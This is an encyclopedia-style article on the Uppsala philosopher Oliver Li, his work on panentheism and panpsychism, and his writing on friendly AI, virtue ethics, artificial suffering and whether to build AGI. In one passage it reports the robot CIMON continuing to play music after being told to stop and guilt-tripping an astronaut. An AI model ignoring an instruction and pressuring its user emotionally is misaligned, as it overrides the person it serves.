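# Oliver Li: philosopher of religion at Uppsala University and writer on artificial intelligence

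## Li's academic career and the route to artificial intelligence

Oliver Li is a philosopher of religion at Uppsala University in Sweden who writes on God, consciousness and, since 2021, artificial intelligence (AI). In the earlier work, Li defends panentheism, the view that the world exists in God while God is also more than the world. In the later work, Li asks how friendly, human-like machines would affect the character of their users, whether anyone should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), and what human-like machines mean for ideas of God and of the human being. AGI is a machine with cognitive abilities at least equal to a human's in all areas. This definition covers only ability, so a machine could meet it without feeling anything. Li nevertheless often discusses AGI together with consciousness and emotion, which makes more sense given Li's earlier work.

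Several researchers publish under the name Oliver Li. RelBib's *Li, Oliver*, a library record for literature on religion, attributes the 2018 book and the articles from 2019 to 2021 to a single philosopher in Sweden.

### Training and posts

Li was already writing about the mind as an undergraduate at Uppsala. In the bachelor's thesis *Neuroscience and the soul* (2012), Li compared physicalism, the view that everything about a person is physical, with dualism, the view that mind and body are different kinds of thing, and considered both in relation to Christian belief.

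Li's doctoral thesis came out in 2018 as the book *Panentheism, Panpsychism and Neuroscience*. Li wanted to develop a philosophical account of consciousness and free will that takes brain research seriously, and to work out how it would affect belief in God. The book opens with natural-science findings about the conscious mind and the problems they raise for theism. Li then treats reductive physicalism, which explains the mind wholly in terms of matter, and dualism as thesis and antithesis, and looks for a position that goes beyond both.

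This gives two candidates, emergence and panpsychism. Emergence is the idea that consciousness appears when matter reaches a certain kind of organisation, much as water is wet although no single molecule of it is. Panpsychism is the view that mind, or something like it, is a basic feature of everything that exists. On this view even an electron has an extremely faint inner side, though it does not think or want anything. Li favours a "process" version of panpsychism, in which the basic constituents of the world are events rather than lasting pieces of matter, and combines it with a weaker form of emergence. The combination is attractive because experience does not have to arise from wholly mindless matter if something mind-like is there from the start. Emergence can still explain why a brain is conscious in a way that a stone is not.

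Li next compares this position with the standard arguments about free will and with scientific research on decision-making, before turning to God. Li judges panentheism the most reasonable conception of God for someone who accepts the rest of the argument. Li closes by working through the consequences for the soul, life before birth and after death, God's action in the world, and the traditional claims that God knows everything and can do everything.

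Li then held research posts at Uppsala. Uppsala University's *Oliver Li*, a staff page from April 2024, lists Li as a researcher in the Department of Theology, in ethics and philosophy of religion, and at the Centre for Multidisciplinary Research on Religion and Society (CRS). Uppsala University's *Affiliated researchers*, a CRS list that was online in March 2026, gives Li's title as associate professor of philosophy of religion. This most likely translates the Swedish *docent*, a title that universities award for scholarly merit and that need not come with a salaried post, so the list does not show who employs Li now.

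### God, mind and process

Panentheism stands between two better-known positions, classical theism and pantheism. Classical theists hold that God made the world and remains distinct from it and unaffected by it, while pantheists hold that God and the world are the same thing. A common comparison for panentheism is a person and their body. When someone burns a hand, the person is hurt, yet the person is more than the hand. In the same way, panentheists think that what happens in the world happens within God and matters to God, but that God is more than the sum of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Panentheism*, both classical theists and panentheists believe that God is present in the world and also beyond it, but only panentheists accept that the world influences God.

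Process theism is the view, drawn from the English mathematician and philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, that God changes and is affected by what happens in the world. If a sick child recovers, a process theist would say that the recovery adds something new to God's experience, while a classical theist would say that God has known of it timelessly and is not changed by it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Process Theism* notes that process theists still hold that God is in some respects eternal and unchanging.

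None of these positions requires the others; a panpsychist can be an atheist, for instance. But the combination Li defends has a long history and was in fashion when Li took it up. *Panentheism and Panpsychism* (Brüntrup, Göcke and Jaskolla 2020), which brings together philosophers of religion and philosophers of mind, describes each view as having become highly attractive in its field.

Between 2019 and 2021, Li published three articles in this area. The first concerns the idea of the ultimate in the work of John B. Cobb, an American theologian who did much to turn Whitehead's philosophy into a Christian theology. Cobb is known for proposing that there is more than one ultimate, so a Buddhist and a Christian may be oriented towards different things and both be right. The last uses mathematical understandings of infinity and connectedness to approach panentheism. One traditional argument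 for panentheism is that nothing can exist outside an infinite God, because anything outside would be a limit.

The middle article, *Creativity in Process-Panpsychist Panentheism, and in the Mind* (2020), matters most for the later work on machines. It begins with Whitehead's idea that creativity is an "ultimate", a feature of reality that nothing more basic explains. According to the abstract, Li first argues that creativity and mentality both go "all the way down", and that panentheists in general can reasonably accept this. Li then turns to the philosopher Philip Clayton, who compares God's relation to the world with the mind's relation to the body. Li reverses the direction of this comparison, reasoning from God to the human mind, and adds the doctrine of *imago Dei*, on which God created human beings in God's image. On this reasoning, creativity that is basic in God should also be present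 in the human mind. With further support from scientific research, Li concludes that the process which results in consciousness is a creative activity and a "re-creation of the world".

This argument belongs partly to theological anthropology, the study of what a human being is, especially in relation to God. A reader who does not believe in God will find little support for the conclusion in the reversed comparison or *imago Dei*, so for that reader it has to rest on the philosophy of mind and the science alone. Li evidently thinks the argument is useful outside theology, because the abstract ends with the suggestion that attempts to create artificial consciousness might benefit from research in this direction.

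A second strand of Li's work is the problem of suffering, the question of why there is so much pain in a world that a good God is supposed to have made. With the Uppsala philosophers Francis Jonbäck and Lina Langby, Li edited a Swedish volume on it in 2022, *Vidgade perspektiv på lidandets problem* ("Broadened perspectives on the problem of suffering"). Li's own chapter, listed in Uppsala University's *Ethics and Philosophy of Religion* publications, is about rebirth, karma and human suffering. Belief in karma changes the problem by connecting a person's present pain with deeds in an earlier life, which makes God less answerable for it. It is also open to the objection that it blames the victim. The topic fits a wider interest in thought from outside Europe. In 2021 Li published a piece on global philosophy of religion and reviewed a book on faith and reason in continental and Japanese philosophy.

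Li then published two books in Swedish. *Gud i allt och allt i Gud* ("God in everything and everything in God", 2023) is an investigation of panentheism, and *Den föränderliga guden* ("The changeable God", 2024) is an introduction to process theism. Both appeared after Li had begun to publish on AI, as did a 2024 review of a book about the origin of the soul, so Li continued to work on the older subjects alongside AI.

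### The move to artificial intelligence

Li moved into artificial intelligence through a research project, "Artificial intelligence, democracy and human dignity", under Anna-Sara Lind, a professor of public law at Uppsala. The Swedish Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation funded it. The project was part of WASP-HS, which Uppsala University's *Wallenberg AI, Autonomous Systems and Software program* describes as a programme on the human and social side of AI, including its ethics and law. In an interview for Uppsala University's *Beyond the current day hype of AI* (2020), Lind spoke of building a platform for younger researchers who want to work across disciplines.

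The project *Artificial intelligence, democracy and human dignity* began on 1 January 2020. Uppsala University's page lists 31 December 2024 as the end date, while the page from Mälardalen University, a partner institution, lists 30 June 2025. An older Mälardalen page lists the December date as the planned completion, so an extension is the most likely explanation, though neither university mentions one.

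The researchers asked whether "strong AI" is possible and, if so, how it would affect democracy, human dignity and human rights. Mälardalen University's older page, *Artificial Intelligence, Democracy and Human Dignity*, defines strong AI as artificial subjectivity, meaning that a machine would have a point of view and experiences of its own. A very capable program with no inner life would not count. The philosophers were to examine whether any artificial entity could have consciousness and free will. The political scientists would then ask whether these entities could have a claim to take part in democratic decisions, and would test public attitudes with survey experiments. The lawyers would work out whether existing categories of legal person could cover such entities or the law would need a new one.

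The applicants were worried about people more than about machines. They reasoned that if something artificial can replace a person's conscious subjectivity, then that subjectivity is no longer unique, and its standing as a bearer of rights and value comes into question. They thought that merely assuming artificial consciousness is possible could have this effect, even if no one ever builds it. The step from "replaceable" to "less valuable" is open to doubt, since few people think that a child matters less because the parents could have another. But institutions might come to treat people as less valuable even if the inference is a bad one.

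Li's part is titled "AI, consciousness, and free will". According to Uppsala University's *Ongoing Research*, it starts from the philosophy of consciousness and the free will debate, and its central question is what an AI would need in order to count as conscious and as having free will and agency. Li also studies how dealing with AI, and seeing it in a certain way, may affect people's ethics and worldviews. This second question is about people, so it can be studied even if no machine is conscious, and without answering the first, which may never be answered. The articles on friendly AI and on whether to develop AGI discuss the second question at length; those on AGI and panentheism, on a novel by Kazuo Ishiguro and on transhumanism stay closer to what a mind or a human being is.

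The project's plan follows the same order as Li's 2018 doctoral thesis, but ends with democracy and law instead of belief in God. In the thesis, Li looked for a workable theory of consciousness, fitted free will into it, and then drew out the consequences for belief in God. The project's philosophers planned to take the available theories of subjectivity, fit a free-willed AI into them, judge the result, and pass the consequences on to colleagues in politics and law.

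Process panpsychism also bears on whether machines could be conscious. If every physical thing has a mind-like side, then so does the material of a computer, and nobody can rule out machine consciousness on the ground that silicon is dead matter. This does not mean that computers are conscious. Panpsychists commonly distinguish a thing with a unified experience, such as an animal, from a collection of parts without one, such as a pile of sand, and a computer might be a complex collection of this kind. On this view, the question is how a computer's material is organised rather than what the material is.

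The university's descriptions give no personal reason for Li's move to AI, so it is only an inference that the theory of mind led him there. The project may instead have prompted the creativity article's closing remark on artificial consciousness, since the article appeared in July 2020, half a year after the project had begun. The influence probably ran both ways, because Li was an obvious candidate for a team that needed a philosopher of consciousness and free will. The remark is also slightly at odds with the project's worry about dignity, because in it Li offers to help the attempts whose presumed success the applicants feared.

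### Public administration, Sámi knowledge and public talks

A second project, "The artificial public servant", runs from 2022 to 2026 under Sandra Friberg, an associate professor of civil law. The same funder, the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation, gave it 6 million kronor, according to the foundation's *Accountability for AI-controlled decision making in public administration*, which lists Li as a co-investigator. Algorithms already take part in Swedish decisions on tax bills, welfare payments and citizenship, and someone should be accountable when such a decision is wrong.

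In Uppsala University's *The artificial public servant*, the researchers distinguish three cases. With simple algorithms, people generally hold a human accountable, although the legal position in Sweden is unclear. With systems that learn and alter themselves, it may be impossible to understand afterwards why a decision was made, yet somebody must be accountable for it. The third case is hypothetical and asks whether a system could itself be held responsible if nobody could tell its behaviour from a human being's and it might have some form of consciousness. Li's sub-project on consciousness and free will, which belongs to both projects, has its clearest practical use here, because philosophers usually tie moral responsibility to agency and control. The first two cases matter far more for the systems that public offices use today, and the difficulty in those cases is mostly legal.

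"On including Sámi-knowledge in LLMs—see differences, accept differences, cherish differences!" was published in 2026. The Sámi are the indigenous people of northern Scandinavia, Finland and the Kola Peninsula in Russia, and LLMs are large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. The title concerns existing technology and whose knowledge goes into it, while most of Li's writing on AI concerns machines that might one day have minds.

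Li also speaks often outside the university, mostly in churches. In May 2022 Li joined a panel in Stockholm called "The brain and eternity", and in September 2023 gave a talk in Sofia Church during an evening that combined a mass with a conversation about alchemy and artificial intelligence. In October 2023 Li joined a panel on cosmology that the Swedish space agency helped to arrange in Uppsala Cathedral, gave a talk on AI and the church in the parish of Årsta-Enskede, and spoke in Järna to the national association of Waldorf preschools about being human in a time of AI. In September 2024 Li gave a lecture in the parish of Söderhamn-Sandarne called "The human being created in God's image – AI created in the human's image?" A month later Li took part in the university chaplaincy's panel on AI and the human being, and in March 2025 Swedish public television interviewed Li about AI and the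 church.

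## Friendly machines, AGI and human moral development

Li's first article on AI, "Problems with 'Friendly AI'" (2021), is a reply to "Friendly AI", a proposal that the philosophers Barbro Fröding and Martin Peterson had published in the same journal a year earlier. All three argue from virtue ethics, which centres on the character traits a person develops rather than on rules or consequences. A virtue ethicist can ask how shouting at a chatbot affects a person's character without first settling whether the chatbot minds.

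Before this exchange, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the phrase "friendly AI" for advanced AI designed not to harm humanity. Fröding and Peterson use it for AI that imitates aspects of human friendship. Such AI would be more like the staff at a good café, who are friendly to customers without being their friends.

### Fröding and Peterson's proposal

In 2018 a talking robot called CIMON went to the International Space Station to work with the astronauts. During a demonstration the German astronaut Alexander Gerst asked for a favourite song. CIMON then kept playing the music when told to stop, accused Gerst of being mean and asked, "Don't you like it here with me?" An improved model, CIMON-2, arrived in December 2019, partly to keep lonely astronauts company.

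Fröding and Peterson spend little time on whether machines should be friendly, which few people would dispute, and more on what friendliness would consist of. They worry more about servile machines than unfriendly ones. Assistants such as Siri and Alexa have human names and take orders in any tone of voice, and people who live with them may come to think of them as artificial slaves.

Fröding and Peterson therefore distinguish three designs. Slave AI behaves as if a human were its master, utility AI as if it served the common good, and social AI as if it were one person's friend. They want designers to replace slave AI with the other two, for two reasons. People acquire virtues by practising them, and a machine that never objects gives them practice in being rude. The habit may also spill over onto people. A customer on an airline's website often cannot tell whether a person or a program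 is answering, so one who is used to bullying programs will sometimes bully a person. Fröding and Peterson support this empirical guess with little more than a comparison with violent films and video games. Neither reason concerns the machine's welfare. They hold that near-future AI has no moral standing, so ordering it about does not wrong it.

Fröding and Peterson base their account of friendship on Aristotle, who divided friendships into those based on mutual admiration, mutual pleasure and mutual advantage. Mutual admiration requires each friend to value the other's character, which a machine cannot do. Friendships based on pleasure or advantage demand less. In one of their examples, a piano teacher likes a doctor who lets her jump the queue at the emergency room, and the doctor likes the free piano lessons. Some scholars still count this as friendship if it contains enough goodwill.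 A machine could copy features of this relationship, such as helpfulness and apparent goodwill. Fröding and Peterson call the result "as-if friendship", in which the user should know throughout that the friend is a machine.

A utility AI might point out on a rainy morning that the bus is quicker and cheaper than the car. A social AI might notice that its user keeps lying on social media, explain why that is wrong and offer exercises for improving. It might even use mild force to stop a drunk user from driving. This is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage, in which Fröding and Peterson say that friendly AI need not confront a user who drinks too much, because only a proper friend has that duty. The difference matters in practice because an AI that never confronts its user is close to slave AI, while one that regularly does so needs considerable authority over the user's life.

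### Three kinds of user

Li thinks the goal is reasonable and asks whom it would help. The article ends with four problems for designers to consider: the character a user already has, whether that character is still forming, what happens to the people the machine replaces, and whether the user believes the machine is an AGI. *Exploring friendly AI interactions* (2024), a bachelor's thesis in philosophy from De La Salle University in the Philippines, responds to these problems.

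Li finds three claims in the proposal: servile or unfriendly machines damage the user's character, friendly machines at least do not damage it, and friendly machines help to build it. Li asks whether each claim holds for people with a settled good character, people with a settled bad character, and people whose character is still developing, especially children.

Li expects a machine's friendliness to make little difference to people of settled good character. Astronauts train to stay calm, so an irritating answer from a companion robot is unlikely to turn one of them cruel. (Li attributes the rudeness to CIMON-2, although Fröding and Peterson reported it of the first model, but this does not affect the argument.) Friendliness would not improve a cruel astronaut either. Such a person would lash out at a bad answer, and might treat a machine worse than a colleague because it feels nothing.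 In both cases, friendly AI is harmless but has no significant benefit.

This is the weakest part of Li's reply. Li admits that people never stop developing and that extreme treatment, such as brainwashing, can change anyone, but assumes that people will meet friendly AI in ordinary situations. An ordinary situation can still change someone if it recurs every day for ten years. Fröding and Peterson also think that people must exercise their virtues to keep them, which gives them a reply to Li. On that view, a patient person who spends most of the working day giving curt orders to software may slowly become less patient, much as a fluent speaker can lose a language. Aristotle partly supports Li, since he thought a settled virtue was hard to shake. Psychologists would need to test how hard it is, and Li offers no experiments on it.

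Li's view of cruel users is just as speculative, and it leaves out the people around them. Fröding and Peterson want friendly machines to set boundaries. A machine that ended the conversation whenever its user became abusive might give that user less practice in abuse, even if it did not improve their character.

Li is more interested in the case of a child looked after by a friendly machine. The child might work out that the carer is a machine, conclude that nothing can hurt it, and get into the habit of misbehaving. The machine's friendliness does not prevent this, because the child's belief that the machine feels nothing causes the misbehaviour, whether or not that belief is true. Drawing on developmental psychology, Li adds that children need to meet a little unfriendliness, because seeing others behave badly and face the consequences teaches them not to do the same. They also need emotional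 attachment to other beings. If virtues are partly emotional skills, a carer without emotions is poorly suited to teaching them.

Li's objection depends largely on how children see machines. A child who cries when a doll goes missing does not seem to be reasoning from the doll's lack of feelings. Fröding and Peterson would also deny that it matters so much whether the user believes the machine has feelings. In their view, the machine's behaviour brings out the virtuous response even if the user knows there are no feelings behind it. If a machine carer calmly stops the game each time a child cheats, the child may well learn not to cheat, but it is less clear that the child would learn to feel sorry. Li's objection is therefore strong against the idea that machines can teach compassion, but weaker against the idea that they can teach manners or self-control.

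Li's objection about misbehaviour would not apply to a child who loved the machine and treated it kindly. Yoldas, also a virtue ethicist, would still object, and in *Ethics of Friendship with AIs* (2023) sees the friendship itself as the problem. Yoldas argues that AI companions do not meet the moral needs people bring to a friendship and may change what people expect of one another. Li wants people to develop morally, while Yoldas places more of the responsibility on designers, especially when companions come into contact with children, the elderly and people with disabilities.

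Li's remarks on what AI could do in 2021 are now out of date. Li wrote before ChatGPT was released, used a robot in orbit as the main example, and assumed that anyone dealing with a machine would know it was one.

### The people whom machines replace

Li's most original point is that a machine can affect the moral development of people who may never use it. Holding a door for an old or disabled person is a good habit that can grow into a virtue. In Sweden, many public buildings have a button that opens the door, so people now have almost no occasion to do this. Li does not object to the buttons, but believes that people who grow up with them may often fail to notice when someone needs help.

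The same is true on a larger scale of childcare, nursing and care of the old. People learn a great deal by looking after others, and fewer will learn these lessons if friendly machines take over the work. Li quotes the American sociologist Sherry Turkle, who asked, about robots in elderly care, whether we really want to make it easier for children to leave their parents.

Fröding and Peterson thought it plausible that machines would replace many human contacts anyway, and asked what those machines should be like. They compare a friendly machine with a servile one and prefer the friendly one. Li instead compares the friendly machine with the person who would otherwise have done the job. In that comparison, friendliness hardly matters and could even be a drawback, since a family will more readily hand a parent over to a pleasant machine than to a rude one.

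The door is not the best example, because a person in a wheelchair who presses the button gets into the building without waiting for a stranger to be kind, and that independence is worth more than the stranger's practice. The same is true of some kinds of care, since many people would rather have a machine than a relative help them in the bathroom. Li's conclusion allows for this, as he claims only that society would have to find other training to replace what it loses. The size of the loss is also uncertain, because a daughter who no longer has to lift and wash her father may visit less often, or may spend the visit talking to him.

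### Machines with feelings

The remaining problem is Fröding and Peterson's assumption that friendly AI is not an AGI. Li points out that a loving partner can change someone's mind with words that would fail if they came from a disliked acquaintance. A machine that people believe has no feelings is therefore at a disadvantage in changing their minds. People might become attached to an AGI with feelings, respect it for its abilities and accept its recommendations more readily.

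Li illustrates this with the television series *Westworld*, in which visitors to a theme park abuse lifelike machines because they see them as mere things. Later, a machine that has become conscious brings out the good in a man called Caleb. The series is fiction and so is not evidence for the idea. Li adds that even a conscious machine would guarantee nothing, since people's treatment of it would still depend on the character they already had.

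Near the end, Li turns to the philosopher John Danaher, who thinks that people should decide how to treat a machine by its outward behaviour alone. When they are unsure whether they owe it anything, they should err on the side of assuming they do. Li suggests that people should therefore presuppose that a friendly machine has emotions and possibly consciousness. This would help the child with the machine carer, if the child could presuppose it. But by Li's own account, people are tempted to misbehave because they believe the machine feels nothing, and nobody can give up a belief at will. People can follow a rule of courtesy without believing that the machine has feelings, and that may be all the suggestion can achieve.

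Li's closing thought, that the problems with friendly AI point to a need for friendly humans, became the title of a Swedish-language piece in the magazine SANS in 2022, "Vänlig AI – eller vänliga människor?" ("Friendly AI – or friendly humans?"). Li published a response on friendly AI and human moral development in the first issue of 2023. Uppsala University, which lists both pieces, does not name the person Li was answering.

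Also in 2023, Li wrote a debate article for the newspaper Aftonbladet with Johan Eddebo, Lars Karlander, Sandra Friberg and Yulia Razmetaeva, headlined "AI-tekniken riskerar göra oss dummare" ("AI technology risks making us dumber"). Judging by the headline, the article is about what people lose intellectually by relying on machines, a worry related to the one about character.

### The case against pursuing AGI

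"Should we develop AGI?" appeared online in 2024 and in a journal issue in 2025. In it, Li moves from how people should design and use machines to whether they should build AGI at all.

According to the abstract, Li starts from recent research and real-life tests that suggest future machines may develop some form of inner life, possibly a rudimentary one. Nobody should therefore rule out artificial suffering, or the possibility that machines could become moral patients, beings that people can wrong and so owe moral consideration. A dog, for example, is a moral patient even though it has no duties to anyone. This gives people a reason to be careful for the machines' sake.

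Li adds that dealing with a machine is becoming more like dealing with a person. Together with virtue ethics, this gives Li a reason against pursuing AGI that concerns people's own moral development. Li concludes that humans should not try to create AGI, and also that humanity should be "extremely cautious" about pursuing it. These conclusions differ, because people could pursue AGI while being extremely cautious.

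Li's position changed in two ways between 2021 and 2024. In the 2021 article, Li saw nothing wrong with friendly AI as a goal, and only humans could be harmed because the machines under discussion had no feelings. In the 2024 article, Li argued that the machine might suffer too. Li also came to see human likeness as part of the case against AGI, having treated it in 2021 as a possible help because people might listen to a machine with feelings.

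The two views can be consistent, since people can also get used to exploiting a being that can move them to kindness. The spill-over that Fröding and Peterson describe would then be most dangerous with the most human-like machines, because habits formed with them would carry over most easily to people. In that case, the effect of a machine's likeness to humans on people's character depends on how they treat it, which is close to what Li said about friendliness in 2021.

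An AGI also need not feel anything, and a much less capable machine might suffer. Anyone who fears artificial suffering therefore has a reason to avoid building machines that feel, whether or not they are AGIs.

In 2021, according to Krzanowski (2024) in *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology*, the German philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on synthetic phenomenology, meaning artificially created experience. Metzinger feared an explosion of human-like suffering on a global scale. Software is easy to copy, so one suffering program could become a million. The summary of his popular essay *Why we should worry about computer suffering* contains a much broader demand, a ban on all AI research until people can make sure that conscious machines will not have hellish lives. Most AI research has nothing to do with consciousness, so the narrower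 moratorium fits the worry better, though Krzanowski rejects even that as unsound.

Any such policy has to work even though nobody knows how to tell whether a machine suffers. Dung (2023), in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, proposes that an approach should do good, guide action, be feasible and be consistent with how little we know. A ban that lasts until someone can rule out machine suffering may never end, because no agreed test exists. Li's argument from character handles this uncertainty better, since it depends on how people see and treat machines and would still hold if someone proved that no machine feels anything. It does worse on feasibility because Li addresses humanity as a whole, which does not decide what companies build.

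Anna-Sara Lind, the leader of Li's own research project, co-wrote a May 2023 piece against a pause in AI research and in favour of more interdisciplinary work and better governance. Uppsala University lists it among the project's publications. Its emphasis clearly differs from Li's, but it does not strictly contradict him, because a society could continue AI research and still decline to build AGI.

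*In defense of artificial suffering*, a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, calls for more research on creating machines that can suffer. According to its abstract, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, the ability to suffer could give machines a human-like ethics. It could also close the "retribution gap", the problem that when a machine does harm there may be nobody it makes sense to punish, and provide a way to control superintelligent robots that might otherwise threaten humanity.

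Li could accept part of this. In 2021 Li argued that a machine without emotions is a poor moral teacher, and the argument could easily be extended to say that such a machine is a poor moral agent. Li has less reason to accept the proposal to control machines through suffering, which would put humans in charge of beings whose obedience depends on pain. This is the relation of master and slave that Fröding and Peterson wanted to keep out of people's homes, except that here the slave would actually suffer.

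### A ban or limits on use

Li's two arguments support different policies. The argument from suffering applies to building the machine, because if a machine can suffer, it can do so even when nobody is using it. Most of the damage to character, however, comes from using the machine. An AGI that designed medicines in a data centre and never chatted with anyone would not give people practice in cruelty, though it might still deprive chemists of work through which they learned patience.

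The argument about character most directly supports limits on use. A government could, for instance, keep machines out of the main role in childcare or restrict how human a companion machine may seem. Li's 2021 article had already called for different designs and stricter rules for different groups of users. A ban on AGI would miss much of the problem, because a companion can seem human enough to affect its user's habits without coming close to matching human ability in every area.

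An argument about moral character can support a ban on building AGI in two ways. One is to argue that limits on use would not hold. Once an AGI existed, companies would have strong reasons to give it a face and a voice and sell it as a friend, and it may be easier to stop a few laboratories from building it than to supervise a billion users. This is plausible, but it is a claim about enforcement and needs evidence about how well such rules work.

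The other is to look at the character of the builders. A person who creates something that may suffer, for profit or convenience, is acting callously even if it turns out to feel nothing, just as someone who fires a gun into a dark house is reckless even if the house is empty. This counts against building the machine, not only against using it. But it has force only if the risk of suffering is serious, so it will not persuade a reader who thinks that machines cannot feel.

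## Human-like machines, God and what it means to be human

How seriously we should take the risk that a machine might suffer depends on what a machine would need to have a mind. Li (2023) took up this question in *Re-creating the world*, a year before publishing the case against AGI.

### What a machine would need

According to the abstract, Li compares common definitions of AGI by what they assume about mind, intelligence and consciousness, and judges the artificial systems of the time amazing but far from AGI. AI has advanced a great deal since 2023, so that judgement no longer carries much weight. The list of necessary features does not depend on it, because what a mind needs does not change as AI systems improve.

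Li draws the features from research on embodiment and situatedness. A mind is embodied if having a body is part of how it thinks, as when someone judges a gap in a fence by the width of their own shoulders. It is situated if it thinks by dealing with particular surroundings, as when a cook remembers a recipe by laying out the ingredients in order. Philosophers who stress embodiment and situatedness usually doubt that a program could gain a mind just by manipulating symbols, since its words would not connect to anything it could touch or need. On this view, a robot would be more likely than a chatbot to gain a mind.

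Li concludes that anyone who wants to build an artificial mind should concentrate on two features. One is self-reflexivity, the ability to make oneself an object of thought. A thermostat registers that a room is cold, but a person can also notice that they are complaining about the cold. A system without this ability would have trouble distinguishing itself from what it perceives, and so could hardly have a point of view. The other feature is the re-creation of the world as an inner world. People can imagine walking through a house they left years ago, or rehearse a quarrel before having it, and a system that only reacted to each input could do neither.

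A self-driving car already has a modest version of both features. It keeps a model of the road with its own position marked, and few people think it is conscious. The car is not a counterexample, because Li calls the features necessary and does not claim that they are enough, but it shows that they give a builder little guidance. Engineers have long known how to make an "inner world" if the term means a useful internal model, but if it means a world that someone experiences, the builder must already know how to make consciousness. Experience is also necessary for AGI only if AGI is defined as including a mind, rather than by ability alone.

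Li considers the objection that the features are too anthropocentric or "biocentric", meaning that they take humans, or living things, as the model for every mind. The objection is reasonable, since an inventor in 1850 who modelled a flying machine on birds might have wrongly listed feathers as a necessary feature. Li keeps the features anyway, and although the article advises people building AGI, it ends with a warning about the risks of creating it.

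In the 2020 article on creativity, Li reached the idea of re-creating the world partly by reasoning from God to the human mind. The 2023 abstract supports the idea with philosophy of mind, so readers who do not believe in God can now assess it too.

### Klara, and marrying a machine

Klara, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021), is a solar-powered machine with a rich inner world. She is an "Artificial Friend", bought as a companion for Josie, a teenager who is seriously ill because of genetic editing meant to make her cleverer. Klara decides that the Sun, which powers her, can also heal people, and bargains with it for Josie's life. Li and Eddebo (2023) use the novel to discuss artificial subjectivity, or inner life in a machine, in their six-page article *The humanity of the non-human*. Johan Eddebo was Li's colleague in the project on AI and human dignity.

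By making Klara the narrator, Ishiguro gives her an inner life, which philosophers cannot establish that any real machine has. The other characters cannot be sure she has one, and one of them asks whether to treat her as a guest or as a vacuum cleaner. In *The Morality of Artificial Friends in Ishiguro's Klara and the Sun*, Stenseke (2022) uses the novel to ask whether artificial entities can deserve moral consideration and whether they can tell good from evil. One of the approaches Stenseke compares is a view "from within". Readers have that view of Klara, while the other characters have to judge her by her behaviour, as people do with actual machines. The novel is not evidence that machines can have experiences, since Ishiguro could have given any object an eloquent voice, but it helps readers see which ways of treating a machine would be cruel if it did have them.

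The plot also contains the dignity project's main fear, that people will seem worth less if something artificial can replace them. Josie's mother, who has already lost one daughter, orders a replica of Josie for Klara to bring to life if Josie dies. The man who builds it believes that a good enough copy would leave nothing out. Klara eventually decides that the copy would have failed, because what was special about Josie lay in the people who loved her. This is a decent answer to the fear, since it makes a person irreplaceable even if someone could copy every memory and ability, but it doesn't help anyone whom nobody loves.

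In 2023 Li also wrote a piece for a general audience called "Varför ska man inte få gifta sig med en AI?" ("Why shouldn't one be allowed to marry an AI?"). The obvious answer is consent. A program without a point of view cannot agree to anything, even if it says yes. The case is harder if the program does have a point of view, because its consent would hardly be free if a company had designed it to want its customer. Li's research on consciousness and free will bears on both cases.

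Marriage is a harder case than friendship because it has legal effects. A spouse can inherit and ask for a divorce, so a machine spouse would have to be some kind of legal person, a question the project gave to its lawyers. A virtue ethicist might also ask what anyone would learn from a partner who never falls ill and never wants something different.

### Moving humans from the centre

When the city of Melbourne gave its trees email addresses so that residents could report damage, many residents wrote to the trees themselves. This is anthropomorphism, which means attributing human qualities to things that are not human. Anthropocentrism is the view that human beings are the centre or the measure of what matters. People can have either without the other. A driver who pleads with an old car to start may still scrap it without regret, and a biologist may care about octopuses partly because they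 are so unlike people.

Li (2023), in *Artificial General Intelligence and Panentheism*, discusses anthropomorphism and anthropocentrism as ways in which humans may relate to AI. Anthropomorphism makes people too ready to see a mind in a chatbot with a pleasant manner, while anthropocentrism could make them overlook an unfamiliar kind of mind in a machine.

According to the abstract, Li argues that panentheism and the prospect of AGI both have implications that count against anthropocentrism. Li concludes that the two are analogous in this respect, but that panentheism points to a stronger rejection of anthropocentrism.

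The part about AGI can be reconstructed as follows. People have often justified the special standing of humans by their reason or their language. If a machine could have these abilities to the same degree, then on this reasoning the standing belongs to whatever has them, human or not. This follows from the possibility of such a machine, even if nobody builds one.

This argument works only against people who base human standing on ability. Someone who thinks that humans matter most because they can love and grieve, or simply because they are our own kind, could keep that view even if a machine outdid every living mathematician. AGI is also defined by human ability, so humans remain the standard. Giving a machine human standing because it meets that standard would do little to change how standing is decided.

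Li describes panentheism as a form of theism that puts more emphasis on God's immanence, meaning God's presence in the world. If the whole world exists in God, as panentheists hold, then a beetle or a glacier exists in God as fully as a human does. Li does not explain in the abstract why panentheism goes further than AGI, but the most likely reason is that AGI would raise the standing of one very intelligent kind of thing, while panentheism connects everything with God regardless of intelligence. The process panpsychism of Li's 2018 book goes further still, because it extends something like mind to everything.

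A panentheist could resist this conclusion. Things that are equally in God need not matter equally to God, just as people value their eyes more than their fingernails although both are parts of the body. Someone could believe that the world is in God and that human beings matter more to God than the rest of it. Panentheism therefore makes it easier to give up anthropocentrism but does not require it.

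The analogy gives very little reason to believe in either panentheism or AGI. Copernicus's astronomy and vegetarianism both make humans less special, but the astronomy is no reason to give up meat. A slightly better argument is that panentheism leads people to expect that humans are not the measure of things, and the arrival of AGI would confirm this. AGI would then be some evidence for panentheism over a religion that puts humans at the summit of the world. But it would be at least as good evidence for atheism, since most atheists never thought the universe was arranged around us. AGI would also confirm only that other things can be as intelligent as humans, not that everything has its being in God.

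Li claims only that there is an analogy, which is much safer, and the analogy is probably most useful to believers. A panentheist who meets an AGI has less to rethink than a Christian whose faith depends on humans being unique. The title of a 2024 piece, "Panenteismens transformerande kraft" ("The transforming power of panentheism"), suggests that Li cares about what the belief does for those who hold it.

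### The image of God

Theologians who write about AI more often start from *imago Dei*, the image of God. Marius Dorobantu, a theologian in Amsterdam and a lifelong player of the board game Go, was shaken when the program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players in 2016. Go masters talk about beauty and harmony as much as calculation, and Dorobantu had thought of these as close to the core of being human. Genesis does not explain what the image of God is. In *Imago Dei in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Dorobantu (2022) distinguishes three readings and asks how a machine of human-level ability would affect each.

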